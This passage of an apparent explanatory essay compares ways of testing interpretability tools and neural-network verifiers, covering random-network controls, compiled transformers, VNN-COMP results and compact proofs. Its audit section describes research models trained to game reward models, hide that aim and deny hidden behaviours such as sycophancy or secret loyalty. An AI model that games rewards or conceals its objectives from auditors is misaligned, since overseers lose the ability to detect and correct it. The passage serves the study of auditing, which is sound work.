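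Artificial networks resemble both the brain and the chip. Like the brain as Sejnowski describes it, they have redundancy and store what they have learned in their connections. But a language model also does thousands of different jobs with the same weights, depending on the prompt, much as the chip runs different games. A researcher who tests three tasks may find a unit that the model needs only for writing poems, but that unit could easily be no more specific to poetry than a Donkey Kong transistor is to Donkey Kong.

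Another objection is that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions together, so no lesion could isolate one. Jonas and Kording concede this and say the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a function in a brain so cleanly. Functions are easier to isolate in artificial networks. The researchers who traced the name-completion circuit used sentences that differed only in who was named, which cancelled out most of the model's other computation.

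The study also left out stimulation. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests setting the inputs of a small group of transistors and watching its output. A logic gate with two inputs needs four trials. An adder for two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, but a few dozen well-chosen sums would probably suggest what it does. But the investigator has to know where the adder begins and ends, and according to the article, nobody knows whether a brain divides into such modules. It is also uncertain whether a trained network does.

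So the study is good evidence against trusting a tuning curve, a lesion map or a rhythm just because it looks meaningful. It is weaker evidence that neuroscience's methods could not work on a network even with better tasks and more interventions.

### Scoring methods by their predictions

Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked when they analysed it. Lindsay argues that this is a risk in any test on a known system, because researchers may steer the analysis towards the answer and then credit the method. Another risk is that methods developed on simple test systems may be good only at finding the tidy mechanisms people already had in mind, while trained networks might work in ways nobody has thought of. Finding an unexpected mechanism would be a more impressive success.

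Lindsay therefore proposes trying neuroscience's tools on trained networks whose mechanisms are still unknown, and grading the results by what they lead to. The lowest grade is for analyses that produce nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret. The next is for results that offer some intuition but no experiment, the third is for results that suggest a definite experiment, and the top grade is for results whose experiment comes out as predicted. Lindsay would test many tools on each of many networks, fixing the list in advance and publishing every outcome. Otherwise a tool that succeeds once in ten attempts will look reliable, because researchers tend to publish only the success.

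Testing the methods on artificial networks also rules out missing recordings as an explanation for failure. A neuroscientist can attribute an odd result to a region that nobody recorded, but every unit in an artificial network is recorded, so a failure to explain the result must come from the analysis. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau argued for such trials again in 2023. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes their view that the trials would be "a much-needed test" of the tools.

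Lindsay's own group has tested single-unit tuning in this way. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that the group found units in an image network that responded only when certain objects were present, like the hypothetical "grandmother neuron" that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. When the researchers traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things, even though their tuning suggested that the network used them to recognise those objects.

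Testing predictions works well for checking a method's findings, but it can't measure what the method misses. If an analysis finds no hidden trigger in an unknown network, there is no positive finding to test, and nobody can tell whether the network has no trigger or the method can't detect it. Measuring misses requires a network known to contain something the method should find.

### Dead salmon and random networks

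In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. If an analysis tests 8,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests, noise alone will produce about eight "active" voxels. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

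*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several activation patterns correlate, at the usual threshold of 0.05, with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance.

A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but it would not explain the probe's success. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations because they are different words, and a probe can learn which is which. The activations therefore contain the information the probe uses, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. To find out what training added, a researcher has to compare probe accuracy on the trained network with probe accuracy on random networks, rather than with chance.

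The paper does this by training the same probe on B copies of the network with different random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose the bank's probe predicts ethnicity from its lending model with 84% accuracy, and 30 out of 100 random copies do at least as well. Then p = 31/101, or about 0.31, and the bank has no good evidence that training made ethnicity easier to read. If no random copy did as well, p would be 1/101, or about 0.01, and even 20 copies would be enough to get below 0.05.

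Comparing each trained network with 100 random copies changed the conclusions of three standard probing experiments. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. The third experiment used a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained word vectors explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore do build on the model's representation of location, but most of what the probe detects is already in the word vectors.

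If the bank's probe fails this comparison, the bank can't claim that the model inferred ethnicity on its own, but the model may still use it.

Sparse autoencoders need the same control. In 2025 Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia models of many sizes, some with trained weights and some with random ones, and had a language model label the features. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. A random network has plenty of features that are active whenever one particular word occurs, and these are easy to label accurately. High scores therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found features that the network learned or uses. Tools that describe activations in whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, may need the control even more because fluent descriptions are easy to believe.

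Fully random weights are not the only useful comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing an alternative hypothesis that matches the claim, and it lists several that are cheap to build:

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input explain the result |
| One block's weights random | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
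| Activations rotated at random | Any set of directions would do as well as the ones reported |
| Labels shuffled | The method would fit any labels |
| A partly trained copy | The result was there before the model learned the task |

The paper also recommends that researchers report how much a finding varies with the random seed, the data and the analysis choices, as a clinical trial reports a range instead of a single figure. If several circuits fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. This seems right as long as nobody later cites the exploratory work as a test.

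### Transformers compiled from known programs

Researchers can measure a method's false alarms by testing it on random networks. To measure its misses, some build a network that implements a known algorithm. In 2023 Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind released *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do.

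One such program calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then attends equally to all positions up to the current one and averages those marks. For the input "a x b x", the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because the mechanism is known, so is what a method should find. A probe should be able to read the marks after the MLP layer, and removing the attention head should destroy the averages but leave the marks intact.

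An answer key like this lets researchers score a search for circuits. If the true circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are right, the method has found 80% of the circuit, and a third of what it reported is wrong. Faithfulness, the usual score for circuits in ordinary models, can't separate missed connections from wrongly included ones.

However, compiled networks are unrealistically neat. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream and most weights are zero, so a method might succeed on them and fail on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by compressing a compiled network until its features had to share dimensions. *InterpBench*, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, goes further by training the weights. The researchers decide which part of the network should hold each variable of a known algorithm. They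 then copy that part's activations from one run to another, as in a test of causal abstraction, and train the network to give the answer the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable were swapped. A further penalty trains the network to ignore swaps in parts that hold no variable. One of the resulting models performs the name-completion task.

These networks have more realistic weights, but the penalty discourages the redundancy that makes real circuits hard to trace. GPT-2 small had eight backup heads that took over when the main ones were removed, while an *InterpBench* model should have none. The answer key also comes from swapping activations, so it may favour methods that do the same. Failure on such a network is strong evidence against a method, but success shows only that it can handle a fairly easy case.

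### Blind audits of hidden objectives

Both kinds of network are tiny, and the algorithms in them are harmless. For a test closer to a real audit, researchers plant a fault in a full-sized language model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. The model's hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They trained the model on made-up documents about these biases, and then on examples of exploiting most of them. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general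 aim as well as a set of habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches through the training data.

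This was a success for internal analysis, because the teams were blind and the objective was far from obvious. But it does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The three successful teams had the weights and the data, and the data included documents that explicitly described the biases. A team with the weights but not the data would have tested the autoencoders' contribution better. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate.

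Automated auditors can repeat the game many more times. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

Testing a tool on a single planted objective cannot show how well it works in general. *AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or being secretly loyal to a country. All the models were trained not to confess. The researchers gave an investigating agent different sets of tools and compared its success with each. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only needed the model's outputs, especially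 those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that did well when tested alone gave the agent no advantage. A tool can find the right evidence without helping if the investigator doesn't recognise it among everything else.

These results are less favourable to internal analysis than those of the 2025 game. They aren't conclusive, since a better investigator might get better results with the same tools. But they mean that an auditor who proposes to rely on a model's internals should show that this works better than asking the model a wide range of questions.

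### Why planted faults may be easier to find

An auditor who finds 80% of planted objectives will not necessarily find 80% of natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model a short burst of extra training on a narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that this training detectably changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the first few tokens of random passages. When they added this difference to the model's activations, it wrote text resembling the extra training data. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed the effect. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace, and there would be no earlier, fault-free copy of the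 model to compare it with.

Planted faults also tend to be easy to describe, because somebody had to write the objective down before training it into the network. The objective may also correspond to features that an auditor can recognise. A natural fault might be a loose collection of behaviours with no name. The players in an audit game also have good reason to think there is something to find, so they keep looking.

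Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because the makers often train the model to hide them, while many models with natural faults have had no such training. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and more thorough training not to confess also made audits harder. The benchmark's success rates therefore depend on the auditor, the tool and the planting method together, and nobody knows which planting method is closest to what ordinary training does.

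Auditors could make these tests more realistic by planting faults in several ways and by including clean models without saying which they are, so that false alarms count too. They could also use faults that arose on their own. For example, if a developer discovers from transcripts that an old model cheated on its tests, a team that hasn't heard about it could audit the model as it was before the discovery. The sample would still be biased towards faults that people can find.

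## What formal verification proves and where it stops

An auditor who has caught every planted fault so far may still miss the next one, because an audit covers a limited number of inputs. Formal verification avoids that limit by proving a theorem of the form

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and P is a condition on the output. X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most one shade per pixel, and P might require "stop sign" to get the highest score. Hadad and colleagues state the same problem in reverse, as a search for an input in X whose output violates P. If the verifier proves that none exists, the theorem holds. If it finds one, anyone can check that counterexample by running the network on it.

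A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but useless. A program that tries 10,000 inputs and certifies any property that holds on all of them always reaches an answer, but it isn't sound.

SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, works somewhat like that second program. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and certifies the property if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report its results on 1,080 properties of two small sentence classifiers. SobolBox certified at least 795 of them. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN,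 found counterexamples to 647 and proved the other 433.

### A bound worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be any number from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper bounds gives y ≤ 2.

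This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because no input produces a 2. For h₁ to be 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, and then h₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1, and every input falls under one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

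Linear bounds can prove it without splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because each bound is still written in terms of x₁ and x₂. Linear bounds are not always this tight. The expression x₂ + h₁ equals the larger of the two inputs, so its true maximum is also 1, but its linear bound, (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, can reach 1.5.

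| Output | Bound from intervals | Linear bound | Bound from two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ + h₁ | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

### Branch and bound

Calculating bounds layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. Most verifiers combine it with splitting into cases, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the output over all of X. If that bound is too weak to prove P, the verifier picks a unit whose weighted sum could be negative or positive, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds the output in each. It discards the cases shown to satisfy P and splits the others again. It can also split the inputs, for example at x₁ = 0.5.

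This procedure must eventually end if every unit in the network replaces negative sums with zero. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unit, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs, whose maximum is easy to find. In the worked example, one comparison settles the signs of both units, so two cases are enough. But if n units can change sign independently, there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

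In practice a verifier may need to check far fewer cases. Many units are stable, meaning that they keep the same sign over the whole of X and never need splitting, and one good bound can settle millions of cases at once. The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. The competition's Relusplitter problems demonstrate this with networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function using more unstable units, which makes them harder to verify than the originals.

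*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It settled 92 of 186 properties of a set of aircraft networks, while three verifiers that split settled all 186.

### Why no method is always fast

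*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes formal verification as "NP-complete and slow". NP-complete means that an efficient method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other famous problems that appear to have no efficient solution. One of them is satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true.

A small network can encode such a formula. Suppose one of its clauses is "A or not B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

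max(0, 1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. The inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output that is zero only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. Adding up max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the inputs does this. A verifier that can decide whether the first output ever reaches 1 while the second stays at 0 has decided whether the formula can be true.

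VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built in a similar way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2025 three verifiers gave correct answers for all of them, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Some cases of an NP-complete problem can therefore be easy, but nobody should expect a method that is fast on all of them, and developers can't tell from a network's size alone how long a proof will take.

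### The main families of verifier

Early verifiers treated a network as a set of constraints. Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to handle units that replace negative sums with zero. It put off splitting a unit into two cases, one for negative sums and one for positive, for as long as possible. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. NeuralSAT, a current tool in this family, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of signs is impossible, it records the conflict and never explores that combination again.

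Verifiers based on linear bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, now perform best. They bound max(0, z) between two lines. The upper line is fixed by its two ends, but the lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier adjusts α for each unit to tighten the final bound, using the same kind of calculation as training. The β refers to further numbers that build the sign choices of each case into the bound. These calculations run well on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. Zhou and colleagues added a step that clips away parts of the region before bounding it again. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut the running time by more than half on one type of controller.

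A third family of methods calculates reachable sets. It starts from X and works out, layer by layer, a shape that contains every activation the network could produce. In the worked example, interval arithmetic allows any point (h₁, h₂) in a square with a corner at (1, 1). At least one unit is always 0, so the true points lie on two edges of that square. The smallest convex shape that contains both edges is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 everywhere in it. Tools such as CORA and NNV use shapes that are easy to calculate from one layer to the next, and lose precision whenever the shape is larger than the true set.

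### Results from the verification competition

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the main track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
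| Proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |

The share barely changed, but the 2026 main track included several harder sets of problems that had been in a side track the year before. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems about photographs in 100 classes, up from 64.5%.

The aircraft networks are the clearest sign of progress. These 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. One property to verify is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (the networks recommend the option with the lowest score). When Katz and colleagues first tried to verify such properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

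Most networks in the competition have between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems set for it. But it settled only 62.5% of the problems for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. Attention layers also multiply activations together and use functions that are not piecewise linear, which makes them harder to bound. The 62.5% somewhat understates what the tool can do on these transformers, because the people who set the problems had removed the images that simple methods could settle.

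### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. In a 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a new and unfinished tool, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. These counts could miss errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

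To catch false proofs, the developers of α,β-CROWN contributed a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. All 50 properties in the 2025 set were false. α,β-CROWN found every counterexample, but NeuralSAT certified 12 of the properties as true and CORA certified 18. The set tests verifiers in the way that planted faults test auditors, although its developers also built the tool that did best on it.

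Rounding is a subtler problem, because the theorem usually concerns a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after every step. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. Their 2026 rules specify which software checks counterexamples, and treat an output that misses the threshold by less than 0.0001 as a borderline case. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but they don't extend the theorem to every machine that might run the network.

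Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, a user who accepts a verdict of "verified" is mostly trusting the verifier's code.

### Small regions and large models

Many of the competition's theorems concern tiny changes to one input. In one set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In typical image problems, each pixel changes by one or a few shades out of 256. These changes don't include shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel or adding a bright sticker in the corner, so a proof of this kind can't rule out that such a sticker acts as a hidden trigger.

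Larger regions quickly become expensive, even for networks whose makers trained them to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report two such results for small colour photographs in ten classes, using the same seven-layer design:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 shades | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 shades | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Guaranteeing stability against larger changes reduced accuracy considerably. Across six networks of this type, α,β-CROWN also failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, and those attempts took about 35 days of computing in total.

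If a network has few inputs, a proof can cover everything it might encounter. Another set of problems checks safety certificates for control systems over their entire range of states, but those systems have only two to six state variables. Even a proof that covers every input may concern only a single decision. Sasaki, writing about a sister competition, distinguishes VNN-COMP's "open-loop" properties from "closed-loop" ones, where the network controls something that moves and its output affects its next input. A steering network might give an acceptable command in every position and still drive a car off the road after a hundred commands, and proving that it won't requires equations for how the car moves.

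These tools are far from being able to verify a whole language model. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than the vision transformers that α,β-CROWN could only partly handle. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ran verifiers on language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, but only on one layer at a time. Because the verifiers do not yet scale to a full model, Ladner and Althoff constructed the set of possible activations separately at each layer instead of calculating it from the text. A theorem about one layer is still useful for checking a replacement network, but it doesn't prove what the model will write.

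### Properties that no formula captures

A verifier, however fast, can only check a property that someone can state precisely. One of the sentence classifiers that SobolBox misjudged is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. No formula defines that set of sentences, so the researchers took known examples, had software generate paraphrases of each, and used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. For each example, X is the smallest box that contains all its paraphrases, and P is the property that the classifier answers "yes" everywhere in the box.

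A proof of that property covers infinitely many points, but the next user's wording could fall outside every box. A box may also contain points that match no sentence, or that match one with a different meaning, so a counterexample may not be a fault that a user would encounter. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

The bank with the lending model could state a more exact property:

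for every application x and any two ethnicities e and e′, decision(x, e) = decision(x, e′)

The competition's new format for properties can express this comparison between two runs of the same network. But a model that never receives the applicant's ethnicity satisfies the property automatically, even if it uses the postcode as a stand-in. To forbid that use, the bank would have to specify how far a postcode may legitimately affect a decision. That is a question of law and policy, which someone must answer before a verifier can check the model.

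### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from the network's outputs to their consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. The verifier could check each plan the network proposes and block any it cannot prove safe, rather than analyse a huge network.

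Small versions of this already exist. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. These problems combine the network with the equations for power flow, so a verifier can check how badly a prediction could violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a line. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 problems.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. A guarantee about the world would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions and a model that captures everything relevant. Dickson thinks that nobody can build such a model for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, and that the best available result is a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time.

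Part of this objection is already in the proposal, which guarantees safety only relative to the world model. A stronger reply is that engineers rarely need an exact model, because a cautious one is enough. For example, proving that the drug pump never harms a patient would require a model of the human body, but engineers need only a limit on the dose to prove that it never delivers more than the lightest patient can tolerate. The drawback is that heavier patients may then get too little of the drug.

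The disagreement is therefore about whether the system can still be useful under a cautious model. It probably can for a pump or a power grid, where the system acts through a few controls and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. This is much less likely for a general chatbot. Whether its text does harm or good depends on what people do with it, and a verifier that blocked every answer it could not prove harmless would block nearly everything.

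### AI-written verifiers and proofs

AI has already changed how people build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378 and gave 58 wrong answers, though it was entered in about half as many sets of problems and ran without a graphics processor.

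AI systems have also become much better at writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This should make it easier to prove ordinary software correct, including the verifiers themselves, and to find arguments that avoid splitting a network into cases. It also weakens one objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' plan, the concern that too few people could write the proofs.

Greater skill at proving would not remove most of the remaining obstacles. A counterexample is a single input, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long, and most computer scientists believe that some true properties of this kind have no short proof. Better provers also would not supply the world model or the measurements that Dickson said were missing, or ensure that a specification matches what people wanted.

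### Internal analysis and proof compared

| | Internal analysis | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of claim | An account of the mechanism that held for the inputs and interventions somebody tried | A property that holds for every input in a defined set |
| Scale | Parts of large language models | Mostly networks with up to a few million parameters; larger ones for small changes to the input; single layers of language models |
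| Need for a specification | Can start without one, and may reveal what it should include | Needs an exact formula before it can start |
| Typical way of being wrong | The account fails on new inputs, or describes a part that the network doesn't normally use | The theorem is true but covers the wrong property or too few inputs; less often, the verifier has a bug |

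## Proofs built on an understanding of the mechanism

A general-purpose verifier divides a problem into cases without using any knowledge of what the network's parts do. Somebody who knows how the network works often needs far fewer cases. For example, if a network names the largest of four numbers and their order barely affects its output, one case can cover every arrangement of the same numbers. A short proof that relies on a wrong or very incomplete account of the mechanism won't establish much, so the strength of its result is a measure of how accurate and complete the account is.

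Gross and colleagues developed this idea, which they call compact proofs, on their 151 largest-of-four networks.

### How the largest-of-four networks work

Each network is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. The researchers worked out the mechanism of one network from its weights, then took measurements on all 151 to confirm that the others work the same way.

The head attends more to larger numbers. Its attention score rises by about 1.236 when the number increases by 1. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. In the list (5, 9, 20, 3), the 20 gets about 800,000 times as much attention as the 9. In (40, 39, 38, 37), the 40 gets only about 71% of the attention.

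The head then copies what it attends to, raising each number's output score according to the attention it receives. Copying is reliable for numbers from about 7 upwards. For smaller numbers, attending to one may raise a different number's score more. This has little effect on average accuracy, because about 0.01% of lists contain only numbers below 7. The order of the numbers matters even less, since mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993 when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention.

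This is a good explanation by ordinary standards, but it doesn't show whether 71% of the attention is enough to produce the right answer, which a proof has to show for every list it covers.

### Shortening the proof

Each proof shows that a network's accuracy, averaged over all 16,777,216 lists, is at least b. The first part is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates this accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second part records that calculation for one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

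| Proof | What it uses | Mean accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Nothing about the mechanism | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| Cubic | The network's division into parts, and the small effect of order | 0.953 | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account of attending and copying | 0.702 | 2²¹ (2 million) |

The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (5, 9, 20, 3), it checks lists such as (5, 5, 20, 3) and (9, 9, 20, 3). The researchers proved that if a network of this design answers 20 on all such lists, it must also answer 20 on the original, because attention takes a weighted average and so the original list produces a mixture of what the simpler ones produce. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order.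 Calculating each part's contribution once and storing it further reduces the computation.

A list counts towards the bound only if all its simpler lists pass. The figure of 0.953 therefore means that about 787,000 lists, or 4.7%, remain unproved, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The unproved lists could easily include 64 that were affected by a hidden trigger.

The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by relying on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The proof can therefore group all numbers well below the largest into a single case and use whichever of them would do the most harm.

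The reduction in computation grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, exhaustive checking would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established a mean accuracy of 88.4%.

### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

A compact proof assumes that the unexplained parts of a network take the most harmful values they could, whereas an ordinary ablation replaces those parts with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. It guarantees that the proof's lower bound on the network's performance holds, but it can also make that bound much too low.

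Suppose two parts of a network each contribute to the margin by which the right answer beats its closest rival:

| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 5 | 1 |
| Part B | −2 | 4 |
| Actual margin | 3 | 5 |

The network gets both lists right. One way to save work in a proof is to treat A and B separately and add their worst values, 1 and −2. The total is −1, so the proof doesn't establish that the network gets either list right. The two worst values never occur together, but treating A and B separately discards the information that would show this.

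The researchers recovered some of the loss by splitting up contributions that depend mainly on one number. They kept the average effect of that number together with the other parts and assumed the worst case only for the small remainder. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

Small errors can also compound. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, which produces a 64 × 64 table dominated by one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so discarding the rest introduces little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix before multiplying and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof established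 nothing.

These errors evidently do not build up like that in the trained network, but nobody has a short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there isn't one. If they are right, understanding the mechanism is not enough for a compact proof, which must also show that everything outside the mechanism is harmless.

### Using proofs to grade explanations

The same difficulty makes these proofs useful for judging explanations. Sub-cubic proofs that kept only the main attention pattern tended to give tighter bounds for networks in which that pattern was more dominant and therefore a more faithful description of the network. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

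Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared several methods against standards from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many of those standards. The method favors explanations that are both accurate, which makes the bound tight, and simple, which keeps the proof short.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to compare two contradictory explanations, a case that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later discussed. The networks learn to combine operations, such as two successive reorderings of four objects. The paper turns the two earlier explanations, and a more complete one of its own, into proofs of minimum accuracy. The more complete explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, which is a better reason to prefer it than its plausibility.

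### MLP layers and larger models

The largest-of-four networks have no MLP layers, which are harder to summarise because each unit bends its input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks with 512 MLP units that add numbers as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 = 11. They found that the units together approximate an integral:

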